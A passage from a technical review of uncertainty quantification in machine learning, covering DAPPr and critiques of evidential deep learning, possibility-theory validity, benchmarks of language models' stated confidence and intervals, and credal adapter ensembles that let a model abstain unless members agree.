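DAPPr beat or roughly matched the other single networks, and on birds it also beat an ensemble of ten. It ran almost as fast as an ordinary classifier. On a set of dog photographs, one pass through the training data took 37 seconds, compared with 36 for the ordinary classifier, and testing took 52 seconds with either method.

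Much of the gain comes from the penalty, which does not follow from the possibilistic calculation. Without it, accuracy on birds fell from 56.0 to 49.6 percent, and average detection across three sets of unfamiliar images fell from 72.2 to 53.7, below plain EDL's 63.8. Ni and colleagues justify the penalty by the possibility-theory principle that a report should not commit to more than the evidence supports, but they chose its strength separately for each data set.

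For language models, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The last two columns of the table give the AUROC, here the chance that a random question from another data set gets a higher epistemic uncertainty than a random OpenBookQA question. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA |
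|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 88.1% | 0.113 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ensemble | 88.5% | 0.089 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| EDL | 87.2% | 0.062 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| IB-EDL | 88.7% | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| DAPPr | 89.5% | 0.031 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

IB-EDL, an evidential method designed for language models, is the closest competitor and is slightly better calibrated. ARC-Easy also consists of school science questions, and the model may be able to answer many of them correctly. A high AUROC shows that the method can distinguish one set of questions from another, but it doesn't show that the method detects ignorance.

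### Relative likelihood and validity

A relative likelihood has a maximum of 1, so it is a possibility function, but it is not necessarily valid. After a single toss of a fair coin, the relative likelihood of "fair" is 0.5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. A valid method assigns the true hypothesis a possibility of 0.5 or less at most half the time, but the relative likelihood does so here every time.

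Martin and colleagues turn relative likelihoods into valid possibilities. For each candidate value, they calculate the probability that data generated by that value would give it a relative likelihood no higher than the observed one. They use this probability, a p-value, as the candidate's possibility.

Three heads in four tosses give a fair coin a relative likelihood of 0.59. Three tails would give the same value, four heads or four tails would give 0.06, and only two heads and two tails would give a higher value. The fair coin's valid possibility is the probability that it produces a result with a relative likelihood of 0.59 or lower. Two heads and two tails occur in 6 of the 16 equally likely sequences, so the possibility is 10/16, or 0.63. For the single toss, the same calculation raises the possibility from 0.5 to 1.

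More data don't always remove the need for the second step. Suppose a network could see so many labels for the same image that the likelihood had the bell shape described by Hieu and colleagues. With three classes, the true vector would have a relative likelihood of 0.1 or less in 10 percent of data sets, which is the most that validity allows. (The satellite formula is valid for the same reason, since it also involves two unknown quantities.) With two classes this would happen in about 3 percent of data sets, but with ten classes it would happen in about 87 percent. The more probabilities there are to estimate, the more the likelihood of the best-fitting vector can exceed that of the true one.

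DAPPr has no such second step, and its output can fail validity in a simpler way. Because every α is above 1, any vector that gives some class a probability of exactly 0 has a possibility of 0. If an image certainly shows a cat, the true vector gives every other class a probability of 0, so DAPPr always gives that vector a possibility of 0. Vectors close to the true one may still have high possibilities, so this may do little harm in practice, but it means the possibilities can't serve as error rates. The network also can't produce a vacuous report, which would be ideal for a completely unfamiliar image because, for any vector, some network could fit all the training data and still output that vector for the image.

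An evaluator also cannot directly check the possibility assigned to each probability vector, because a test image comes with a label but not with its true probabilities. Ni and colleagues show that DAPPr's probabilities are well calibrated on CIFAR-10 and on dog breeds, but this tests only the vector with the highest possibility.

### The case against evidential deep learning

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that training on labels cannot teach a network to report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. At a minimum, the paper requires the reported uncertainty to shrink as the sample grows and to vanish in the limit.

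The main part of an evidential loss is the average penalty for a probability vector drawn at random from the network's distribution. With the Brier score or cross-entropy, the penalty for the mean vector is never higher than this average. If the loss had no other part, the network could therefore minimize it by putting all its weight on one vector. After seven heads in ten tosses of a coin, it would report complete certainty that the coin's bias is 0.7.

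EDL and similar methods therefore add a term, multiplied by a constant λ, that rewards spread-out distributions. Bengs and colleagues prove that the combined loss violates the second condition if λ is too large and the first if it is too small, though their proofs may not cover some values in between. In their simulation of ten tosses of a fair coin, the reported uncertainty ranged from 0 to 9.96, out of a maximum of 9.97, depending only on λ.

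*Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a wide class of these losses trains the network towards a target that does not depend on the sample size. The paper recommends adding uncertainty about the model itself, by training several networks on resampled data and then training one network to imitate them. This takes more computation.

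Ni and colleagues reply that EDL never defines the epistemic uncertainty it is supposed to learn, whereas DAPPr starts from the possibilities of network weights. This difference is real, as a simple case shows. If an image is seen 100 times, 50 times with each of two labels, the possibilities of the weights lead to a Dirichlet function with α = (50, 50), which sharpens as the data grow.

But the training loss uses the simplified target, which treats each label separately. For the same image, the loss is lowest when both α's equal the number *a* that minimizes

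h(2*a*) − h(*a*) + λ*a*², where h(t) = t log t − (t − 1) log(t − 1).

The number of labels does not appear in this formula, so the solution is the same for a hundred labels as for a million. With λ = 0.002, the value used for CIFAR-10, *a* is 4.3 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.23. With λ = 0.0002, the value used for birds, *a* is 8.9 and the epistemic uncertainty is 0.11. With no penalty, *a* grows without limit even when there are only two labels. The criticism therefore applies to DAPPr's loss, but not to the theory it starts from.

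Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation fails when identical inputs have conflicting labels, but they say this is rare. Identical photographs are rare, but Bengs and colleagues point out that any learning method has to treat similar inputs as evidence about one another. A group of similar, ambiguous images therefore poses the same problem as repeated tosses.

In an experiment on CIFAR-100, DAPPr's epistemic uncertainty fell steadily as the training set grew, while EDL's sometimes rose. This is compatible with the coin calculation, because most of those images have one clear label, and the loss always rewards a larger α for a clear label. A better-trained network will output a large α for more new images. The experiment shows that DAPPr's uncertainty falls appropriately with more data of this kind, but not that DAPPr can distinguish a well-studied coin from a new one.

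### Using the scores

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, observe that detecting unfamiliar inputs only requires an uncertainty measure to rank them above familiar ones. A measure can do this well even if its size has no meaning, which explains how EDL can fail in theory and still be useful. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) accepts the criticism and uses EDL as a practical proxy for uncertainty when estimating the relevance of search results. DAPPr's α₀ can be read the same way. It takes little compute and is effective for deciding which inputs a person should check.

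A developer who needs possibilities with a guarantee can apply conformal prediction to the trained network, using 1 − α_k/α₀ as the nonconformity score for class k. If the new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, the resulting p-values are valid possibilities once the largest is raised to 1. The developer can report α₀ separately to warn that an image may not meet that condition.

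## Asking a language model for ranges and possibilities

DAPPr requires training the network, which is impossible for someone who can only send questions to a commercial language model. That person can still ask the model for its confidence, and asking for a range or for possibilities takes no more effort than asking for one number. It is harder to know whether the reply is informative, and most tests so far have looked at confidence given as a single number.

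### Single stated confidences

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and requested a confidence from 0 to 100 with every answer. With only the relevant documents available, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated 90 or more for all 123 answers, with an average of 98.5, and 83 percent of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90 or more for 97 answers, with an average of 94.5, and 95 percent of those were right. The expected calibration error works out at 0.16 for GPT-5.6-sol and 0.05 for Fable 5.

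GPT-5.6-sol's confidence was also nearly useless for finding mistakes. The model stated a confidence of at least 90 throughout, although it correctly answered every question designed to take two linked look-ups and only two-thirds of those designed to take five. Its overall accuracy was probably somewhat higher than measured, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers in unexpected formats, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

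Other models' confidences do carry information. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded their confidences with the Brier score, where lower is better. Fifty of the questions, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, were unanswerable without inside knowledge. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 percent confidence would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

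The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.103 is partly due to answering more questions correctly. But the model was right 82.7 percent of the time, and stating 82.7 percent confidence in every answer would have given a worse score of 0.143. Its stated confidence therefore helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories of question, so overconfidence is not universal.

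Results on difficult reasoning are mixed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but 0.27 for Gemini 3. *Probability Is Not Enough* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured an average calibration error of 0.35 on competition mathematics for eight open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, and errors of 0.32 to 0.40 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

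The worst figures come from a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, described in Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). A wiki article of the same name attributes to Scale AI calibration errors of 0.50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.46 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.49 for GPT-5 Pro in February 2026. These numbers are higher partly because the test's organizers accepted only questions that several earlier models had got wrong, which favours questions that models answer wrongly with confidence. The organizers also square the gaps between confidence and accuracy, average them and take the square root, which raises the result by giving large gaps more weight.

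### Four ways to ask

A record of a model's past answers can be used to correct a badly calibrated confidence score, but it doesn't show why the model was unsure. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of asking which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup. England and Wales hosted it together, so a model that has all the facts may still divide its confidence between "England", "Wales" and "United Kingdom". A model that has no knowledge of cricket may divide its confidence the same way. Yang and colleagues want to measure the ambiguity in the question separately from the model's lack of knowledge. They avoid the terms aleatoric and epistemic because researchers still dispute how those apply to language models.

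They wrote four prompts, each of which asks about every candidate answer:

- Betting prices: the most the model would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the answer is right. The prices must add up to exactly $1.
- Ranges: the smallest probability that the model considers plausible and the largest that it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1.
- Separate estimates: a single probability from each of several models, or from several runs of one model. The lowest and highest estimates become the ends of a range.
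- Possibilities: a score from 0 ("impossible") to 1 ("fully plausible"), with another score for the possibility that the right answer is not on the list.

For open-ended questions, the model first generates the list of candidates itself.

The betting prompt uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's interpretation of probability. A bet that returns $1 with probability 0.6 is worth 60 cents on average. If a bettor's prices for three answers were 60, 30 and 20 cents, buying all three bets would cost $1.10 and return $1, a certain loss. Yang and colleagues measure ambiguity by the entropy of the prices, which is 0 when one answer is priced at $1 and highest when all the prices are equal. No money changes hands, so the prompt gives the model no incentive to price honestly. Designing a reward for honest ranges is a separate problem.

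### The consistency check and the imprecision score

A program checks each reply and prompts the model again if the numbers are inconsistent. For ranges, the lower probabilities must add up to at most 1 and the upper ones to at least 1. These conditions ensure that some probability distribution fits all the ranges, because if every answer's probability rises steadily from its lower value to its upper one, the total must equal 1 at some point.

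The conditions do not ensure that every number is attainable. Suppose a model gives three answers these ranges:

| Answer | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *b* | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| *c* | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The lower probabilities add up to 0.8 and the upper ones to 1.4, so the reply passes. But *b* and *c* together have a probability of at least 0.3, which leaves at most 0.7 for *a*. In a coherent report, the range for *a* would be 0.5 to 0.7, and a program could make that correction automatically.

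To measure the imprecision of the whole reply, Yang and colleagues use the widest range of any event, the same measure that Chau and colleagues applied to conformal prediction. Checking every event would take too long for a long list of answers, so they use an upper bound instead:

imprecision ≤ 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities).

This holds because the probability of any event is at least the sum of the lower probabilities of the answers inside it, and at most 1 minus the sum for the answers outside it. The difference between these limits is 1 minus the sum for all the answers. Here that difference is 0.2, the width of the corrected range for *a*.

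The bound can also be much too high. Suppose three separate estimates for *a*, *b* and *c* are (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). The lower probabilities of *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0, so the bound is 1, the same as for a vacuous report, even though no event has a range wider than 0.5.

Yang and colleagues judge the model's chosen answer alone by the width of that answer's range. This width depends on the upper probability, which their program does not check. In the example, the unattainable upper probability of 0.9 would double the width for *a* from 0.2 to 0.4.

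For possibilities, they divide all the scores by the largest, so that the top one becomes 1. The imprecision is the second-largest rescaled score. To judge a single answer, they take its score and the score for "a different answer" and divide the smaller by the larger.

### The letter-shifting experiment

There is no ground truth for how ignorant a model is, so Yang and colleagues built a task in which they could control ambiguity and ignorance separately. GPT-5-mini had to work out a rule from examples and apply it to a new string. The rule shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moves the last letter to the front. For example, APPLE becomes NCCYR and then RNCCY. Each output letter also becomes lower case with probability *p*. The grader ignores capitalization, so this noise makes several outputs equally acceptable without changing the rule.

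They first fixed the number of examples at 80 and raised *p* from 0 to 0.5. Uncertainty measured by plain confidence or by betting prices rose roughly in line with the noise. The imprecision of the ranges and of the separate estimates hardly changed, which is the expected result if imprecision measures only missing knowledge. The possibility score rose at first and then levelled off.

They then fixed *p* at 0.25 and increased the number of examples from 0 to 80. With more examples, GPT-5-mini made fewer errors and gave narrower ranges. Imprecision also fell for separate estimates and possibilities, but the uncertainty from plain confidence stayed high.

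This is good evidence that the prompts measure different things, but the comparison may be unfair to plain confidence. At *p* = 0.25, a five-letter output is entirely in capitals only 24 percent of the time, so even a model that knew the rule perfectly should have low confidence in any exact string. The ranges may have narrowed because GPT-5-mini registered how much it had learned, or only because the prompt contained more examples. Repeating one example 80 times would help to distinguish these explanations, since the repetitions add length but no information.

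### Results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the scores could pick out wrong answers to real questions. For this test, they drew 200 questions each from MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice exam questions, and from MAQA and AmbigQA, which have open-ended factual questions. They kept only questions with a single right answer. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over five repetitions. This is the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. "Top four" is an older method that prompts the model for its four best answers with their probabilities but uses only the probability of the first.

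| Model and questions | Plain confidence | Top four | Ranges | Separate estimates | Possibilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.873 | 0.862 | 0.880 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.775 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.793 | 0.743 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.747 | 0.786 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.703 | 0.730 | 0.698 | 0.681 |
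| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.713 | 0.598 | 0.678 |

Asking for ranges helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding 0.04 to 0.05 on every set, but made almost no difference with GPT-5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. On MMLU-Pro, the top-four prompt produced more than half of Gemini's gain without asking for any imprecision, so some of the benefit may come from making the model consider alternatives.

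Separate estimates did best on all three sets with GPT-5 but fell well below plain confidence on one set with Gemini. They also require five runs per question, whereas ranges and possibilities cost about as much as plain confidence. The study did not include the average of five plain confidences, which would have been the natural comparison at the same price. (Developers can also get separate estimates by fine-tuning several copies of a model.)

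Betting prices were the best way to detect ambiguous questions, better than directly asking the model for the probability that a question was ambiguous. For questions that might be both ambiguous and unfamiliar, Yang and colleagues multiplied the entropy of the prices by the imprecision, and the product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the older methods did. But the product is 0 whenever either factor is 0, so a model that gave two answers a probability of 50 percent each, with no imprecision, would appear to have no uncertainty.

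### Possibilities and incomplete lists

Yang and colleagues recommend using possibilities for open-ended questions, where the right answer may be missing from the list. The theory supports this because a model can raise the possibility of "none of the above" without lowering any other score, whereas probabilities must add up to 1.

The table shows the opposite. Asking for possibilities instead of plain confidence raised scores on multiple choice, where the list is complete, from 0.859 to 0.874 with GPT-5 and from 0.733 to 0.786 with Gemini. It lowered them in three of the four open-ended comparisons. GPT-5's gain and both of Gemini's open-ended differences are too small to interpret. Gemini's gain on multiple choice and GPT-5's two open-ended losses of about 0.03 are large compared with the variation between repetitions, although a different set of 200 questions might still give different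 results.

The losses are little evidence against the recommendation, because the method judges a chosen answer by comparing "this answer" with "a different answer", and those two options cover every case. A direct test would remove the right answer from some of the lists and check whether the possibility of "none of the above" goes up.

The imprecision score also ignores whether a range is high or low. Suppose the model gives its answer a possibility of 0.9 and a different answer 0.3. Dividing by the larger score gives 1 and 0.33, so the chosen answer has a range of 0.67 to 1. If the scores are swapped, the range is 0 to 0.33. The width is 0.33 in both cases, although the chosen answer is much more likely to be wrong in the second. This flaw could matter most on open-ended questions, where even the best of many candidates may be improbable. It cannot fully explain the score's weak results,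 since stated ranges have the same flaw and did better.

Ranking answers by their lower probability would avoid the problem, and another result from Yang and colleagues suggests this is worth trying. On AmbigQA, the answer with the highest lower probability matched the model's own choice more often than the answer with the highest upper probability or the highest single probability did.

### What a ranking test leaves open

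AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If we shrank every stated range to a tenth of its width, so that 0.5 to 0.9 became 0.68 to 0.72, the order of the widths and every figure in the table would stay the same, even though the new ranges would imply far more precision. Yang and colleagues' study therefore does not show that the stated ranges are calibrated.

Testing this would take little extra work. An evaluator could collect all the answers with a range of about 0.6 to 0.8 and check whether between 60 and 80 percent of them are right. For possibilities, the evaluator could run the validity check described earlier. Since a vacuous report passes both tests, the evaluator would also have to report how wide the ranges are.

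Yang and colleagues compared the model's probabilities with reference probabilities, which other researchers had estimated from how often each answer appears with the question in a large body of text. The stated ranges tended to be wider where the model's probabilities were further from the reference. The widths therefore carry some information about error, but this result concerns only how they rank, not whether they are the right size.

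### Intervals for quantities

Calibration is easier to test when the model gives an interval for a number, because the true value either falls inside it or does not. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 models for 90 percent intervals in numerical forecasting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals contained the outcome most often, at 79.1 percent of the time, followed by Grok 4's at 76.4 percent and GPT-5.4's at 75.3 percent.

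*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports much worse results for population statistics such as disease rates and labour market figures. The 95 percent intervals of eleven models contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. Larger models gave more accurate estimates, but more reasoning effort did not consistently help.

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, asked language models for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, which is about 10¹³. The models were small and are now old. Their 99 percent intervals contained the right answer about 65 percent of the time, and asking for higher confidence hardly helped.

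Intervals at several confidence levels form a possibility distribution if each interval lies inside the next, as with the expert's nested statements about the treaty. Suppose a model's 90 percent interval for the pennies runs from 10¹² to 10¹⁴ and its 99 percent interval from 10¹¹ to 10¹⁵. Then 10¹³ has a possibility of 1, 10¹⁵ has a possibility of 0.1, and 10¹⁶ has a possibility of 0.01. A user can therefore get a possibility distribution from a model by asking only for confidence intervals.

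Validity then requires the true value to fall outside the 90 percent interval at most 10 percent of the time, and likewise for the other levels. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini in Epstein and colleagues' study.

| Interval requested | Possibility just outside it | True values outside, if valid | True values outside, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | at most 10% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.05 | at most 5% | 41% |
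| 99% | 0.01 | at most 1% | 36% |

For the distribution to be valid, values outside the 99 percent interval would need a possibility of at least 0.36 instead of 0.01. The table also shows that the intervals were not always nested. The 95 percent intervals missed the truth more often than the 90 percent intervals, which would be impossible if each 95 percent interval contained the 90 percent interval for the same question. Before converting such replies to possibilities, a program would have to widen the outer intervals until they cover the inner ones.

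Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it had access to only part of its probability distribution. If that part holds 65 percent of the probability, a 90 percent interval within it covers about 59 percent of the full distribution (0.9 × 65), and a 99 percent interval covers about 64 percent. This explanation reproduces the plateau, but they present it as an assumption rather than an established mechanism.

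The practical remedy is conformal prediction. For each of a set of past questions, Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true value lay outside the stated interval, counting the distance as negative if the value lay inside. They then extended both ends of every new interval by a distance that about 99 percent of these measurements did not exceed. Coverage rose to almost exactly the requested level. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* reports that conformal prediction also corrected intervals that were much worse. Because the correction is the same for every question, it can make intervals needlessly wide on questions the model could already answer accurately.

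### Words instead of numbers

Models more often express doubt in words such as "likely" or "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to put a number from 0 to 100 on eleven such expressions and compared the results with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but placed "possible" at about 51 on average, compared with 37 for people. The human average is misleading because some people take the word to mean a chance near 0 and others a chance near 50. Possibility theory gives the word a third meaning, under which a fully possible event can have any probability. A model asked for "possibility scores" may therefore not use the scale as the theory defines it.

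A developer can check how often answers containing a particular hedge are right, instead of deciding what the hedge ought to mean. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) first converted models' hedges to numbers using a table of 115 expressions rated by people. With GPT-4o, these numbers identified wrong answers better than two standard methods on science questions, but did worse than chance on school mathematics. Duan and colleagues then fitted a number to each expression from the model's record of right and wrong answers, which improved the results. Rare expressions such as "faint chance" provide too little data, so the method also uses the records of expressions with similar meanings.

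## Language models that answer only when an ensemble agrees

A range obtained by prompting depends on what a model writes about its own confidence. A developer who has the model's weights can instead make several versions of it and measure how much their probabilities differ. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) treats those probabilities as a credal set and lets the model answer only if one answer is more probable than the others under every distribution in the set.

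### From an ensemble to a credal set

Training several complete language models would be very expensive, so Manchingal and colleagues trained five adapters per model instead. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for a task while the original model's weights stay fixed. They trained each adapter on a different random resample of the training questions, which took about one GPU-hour per adapter. The adapters also differ in size, learning rate and which parts of the network they change. Disagreement among the adapters should therefore show how much an answer depends on choices that the data do not settle.

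Suppose three adapters have to name the city where Interpol has its headquarters.

| | Paris | Lyon | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| First adapter | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Second adapter | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third adapter | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Lower probability | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Upper probability | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The credal set contains the three distributions and every weighted average of them. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the lower and upper probabilities of any event are the smallest and largest probabilities that the ensemble members assign to it.

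An ordinary ensemble reports the average and answers Paris, but the headquarters are in Lyon. Manchingal and colleagues instead apply a rule called interval dominance, under which one answer beats another if its lower probability is higher than the other's upper probability. The model returns every unbeaten answer, so it gives a single answer only when one is left. Here Paris has the highest lower probability, 0.3. That is above the upper probability of "other", 0.1, but below that of Lyon, 0.6, so the model returns both cities.

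The rule requires agreement rather than confidence. If all three adapters gave Paris 0.4 and two other cities 0.3 each, the model would commit to Paris despite a 0.6 probability that Paris is wrong. Agreement on the favourite is not always enough, though. Suppose one adapter gives Paris 0.5 and Lyon 0.45, and another gives them 0.4 and 0.35. Both favour Paris, but its lower probability of 0.4 does not exceed Lyon's upper probability of 0.45, so the model would not commit to Paris. Less cautious decision rules would. If there are only two possible answers, agreement on the favourite is always enough.

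### What a possibility distribution would forget

A possibility distribution that covers this credal set must give every event a possibility at least as high as its upper probability. If Paris ranks first and Lyon second, Lyon has the same possibility as "Lyon or other". The third adapter gives "Lyon or other" a probability of 0.7, so the possibility of Lyon must be at least 0.7. The tightest distribution is therefore 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Lyon and 0.1 for "other".

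| Answer | Range from the ensemble | Range from the possibility distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 1 |
| Lyon | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.7 |
| Other | exactly 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Every adapter gives Lyon at least 0.2, but the possibility distribution allows it to have no probability at all.

Interval dominance still returns both cities after the conversion, but in other cases the lost information changes the decision. The second-highest possibility is always 1 minus the favourite's lower probability, so interval dominance can select the favourite only if that lower probability is above one half. If every adapter gives Paris 0.45 and none gives any other city more than 0.3, interval dominance selects Paris from the ensemble's probabilities but not from the possibility distribution.

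### Extending the rule to open-ended answers

For multiple-choice questions, the method uses only the first token of the answer, which is normally the letter of an option, so each adapter runs once and generates no text. In open-ended answers, adapters can agree on the content but start with different tokens. Manchingal and colleagues give the example of a question about what families make for Diwali, asked about a passage on the festival. One adapter gives "special" a probability of 0.94 as the first token. Another gives it 0.03 because it assigns more probability to "Special" with a capital letter. Four tokens remain unbeaten, so the rule cannot select one.

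The open-ended version therefore compares meanings:

1. Build answers token by token, keeping up to eight partial answers and recording every adapter's probability for each. Drop a partial answer when its upper probability falls below the lower probability of the best finished answer.
2. Ask every adapter whether two finished answers mean the same thing, and group them only if all the adapters say yes.
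3. For each adapter, add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. The leftover probability belongs to answers that the search never wrote out.
4. Add the leftover to the upper probability of every group, in case all of it belongs there, and apply interval dominance. The winner's lower probability must also be at least as large as the largest leftover.

In the Diwali example, the five distinct finished answers, including "special food" and "special holiday meals", form a single group. The adapters give that group probabilities from 0.776 to 0.872, and the leftover is at most 0.224, so the model commits to an answer, which is correct. The leftover makes the rule more cautious. When Manchingal and colleagues ignored it, Llama answered 66 percent of questions about passages instead of 40 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 95 to 90 percent.

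### Results on multiple-choice questions

The experiments used three small models from 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each answered 500 questions from OpenBookQA and 500 from ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions that the adapters had not been trained on.

| Model and questions | Share answered | Options in the average set | Sets with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
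| Llama, OpenBookQA | 83% | 1.29 | 97% |
| Gemma, OpenBookQA | 86% | 1.30 | 98% |
| Qwen, OpenBookQA | 91% | 1.17 | 96% |
| Llama, ARC-Challenge | 73% | 1.50 | 89% |
| Gemma, ARC-Challenge | 88% | 1.20 | 93% |
| Qwen, ARC-Challenge | 89% | 1.14 | 91% |

The models gave a single answer for 73 to 91 percent of questions, and 89 to 98 percent of those answers were right. The sets are small on average mainly because most contain only one answer. When a model did not settle on one, it typically returned two or three of the four options.

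Most of the accuracy comes from using an ensemble. Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the same adapters and let the average answer the same share of questions, choosing those where its entropy was lowest. Its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the credal method's in all six cases. The credal method adds a rule for deciding how many questions to answer.

They also ran the calibration check that was missing for prompted ranges. They grouped questions by the midpoint of the chosen answer's range and compared each group's accuracy with the average lower and upper ends of its ranges. Accuracy fell between these averages in 24 of 30 groups, without any calibration step. But four of the six misses were in the most confident groups, which hold most of the questions, so more than half of all questions are in groups where accuracy fell outside the range. In these four groups, accuracy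 was only 1 or 2 points below ranges such as 0.97 to 1, and some of the shortfall could be due to chance. The ranges in the less confident groups covered about half the scale, so accuracy could easily fall inside them.

Each OpenBookQA question comes with a helpful fact. When Manchingal and colleagues corrupted that fact, the share of questions answered fell from 87–92 percent to 65–71 percent, and at least 89 percent of the remaining answers were still right. A model can answer many of these questions from general knowledge, so answering about two-thirds of them was reasonable.

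### Results on open-ended questions

CoQA contains questions about a passage. It is a harder test of abstention because a wrong passage usually makes the question unanswerable. TriviaQA contains factual questions, with or without a passage. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models, each on 250 questions.

| Questions | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers | Accuracy if it always answered |
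|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% | 74–78% |
| CoQA, wrong passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 12–14% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 24–46% | 95–96% | 56–77% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 76–86% |

The rule withheld nearly all answers when the passage was wrong, but most of the few it gave were incorrect. The averaged ensemble also did well. With its threshold set to answer the same share of questions as the rule on intact passages, it answered at most 8 percent of the questions with corrupted passages. On Gemma, it answered more than twice the share of these questions that the rule did.

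The rule failed in the last row. Given the right passage, the models' best answers were correct about four times out of five, but the rule withheld almost all of them. One adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals, and about 80 percent of the probability was on answers that the search never wrote out.

The open-ended method is also slow. Without a supplied TriviaQA passage, the search takes 7 to 12 seconds per question, and comparing meanings takes another 5 to 12. Semantic entropy, a standard method that samples 16 answers from one model and measures how much their meanings vary, takes 2 to 3 seconds.

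### A hidden threshold of one half

Manchingal and colleagues emphasize that their rule has no threshold to tune. They also tested a rule with a threshold, under which the system commits to the best answer when that answer's lower probability reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the two rules led to the same decision on all but nine of 2,250 open-ended questions.

This agreement follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If the search finds two meanings, their probabilities and the leftover add up to 1 for each adapter. The second meaning's upper probability includes the leftover, so it equals 1 minus the first meaning's lower probability. The first meaning can therefore win only if its lower probability is above one half. If the search finds only one meaning, the extra condition in step 4 gives the same cut-off. The rule can select a meaning whose lower probability is below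 one half only when the search finds three or more, because the other meanings then split the remaining probability.

A cut-off of 0.5 suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the cut-off should be 0.8. With Llama on CoQA, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would reduce the share of questions answered from 40 to 16 percent and raise accuracy from 95 to 100 percent. A developer who knows the ratio of harm to benefit should therefore set the cut-off explicitly.

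### How the choice of members sets the width

The number of adapters also affects how often the model answers, because adding one can only widen a probability range or leave it unchanged. In the Interpol example, the model would have answered Paris with only the first two adapters, since Paris's lower probability would have been 0.6 and Lyon's upper probability 0.3. The third adapter prevents that answer, and adding a hundred more that agreed with the first would not restore it. A single badly trained adapter can therefore stop the model from answering.

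Manchingal and colleagues measured this effect with Llama on a separate set of CoQA questions. The first-token version answered 39 percent of questions with two adapters and 27 percent with five. The rate for the version based on meanings hardly changed, falling from 43 to 41 percent.

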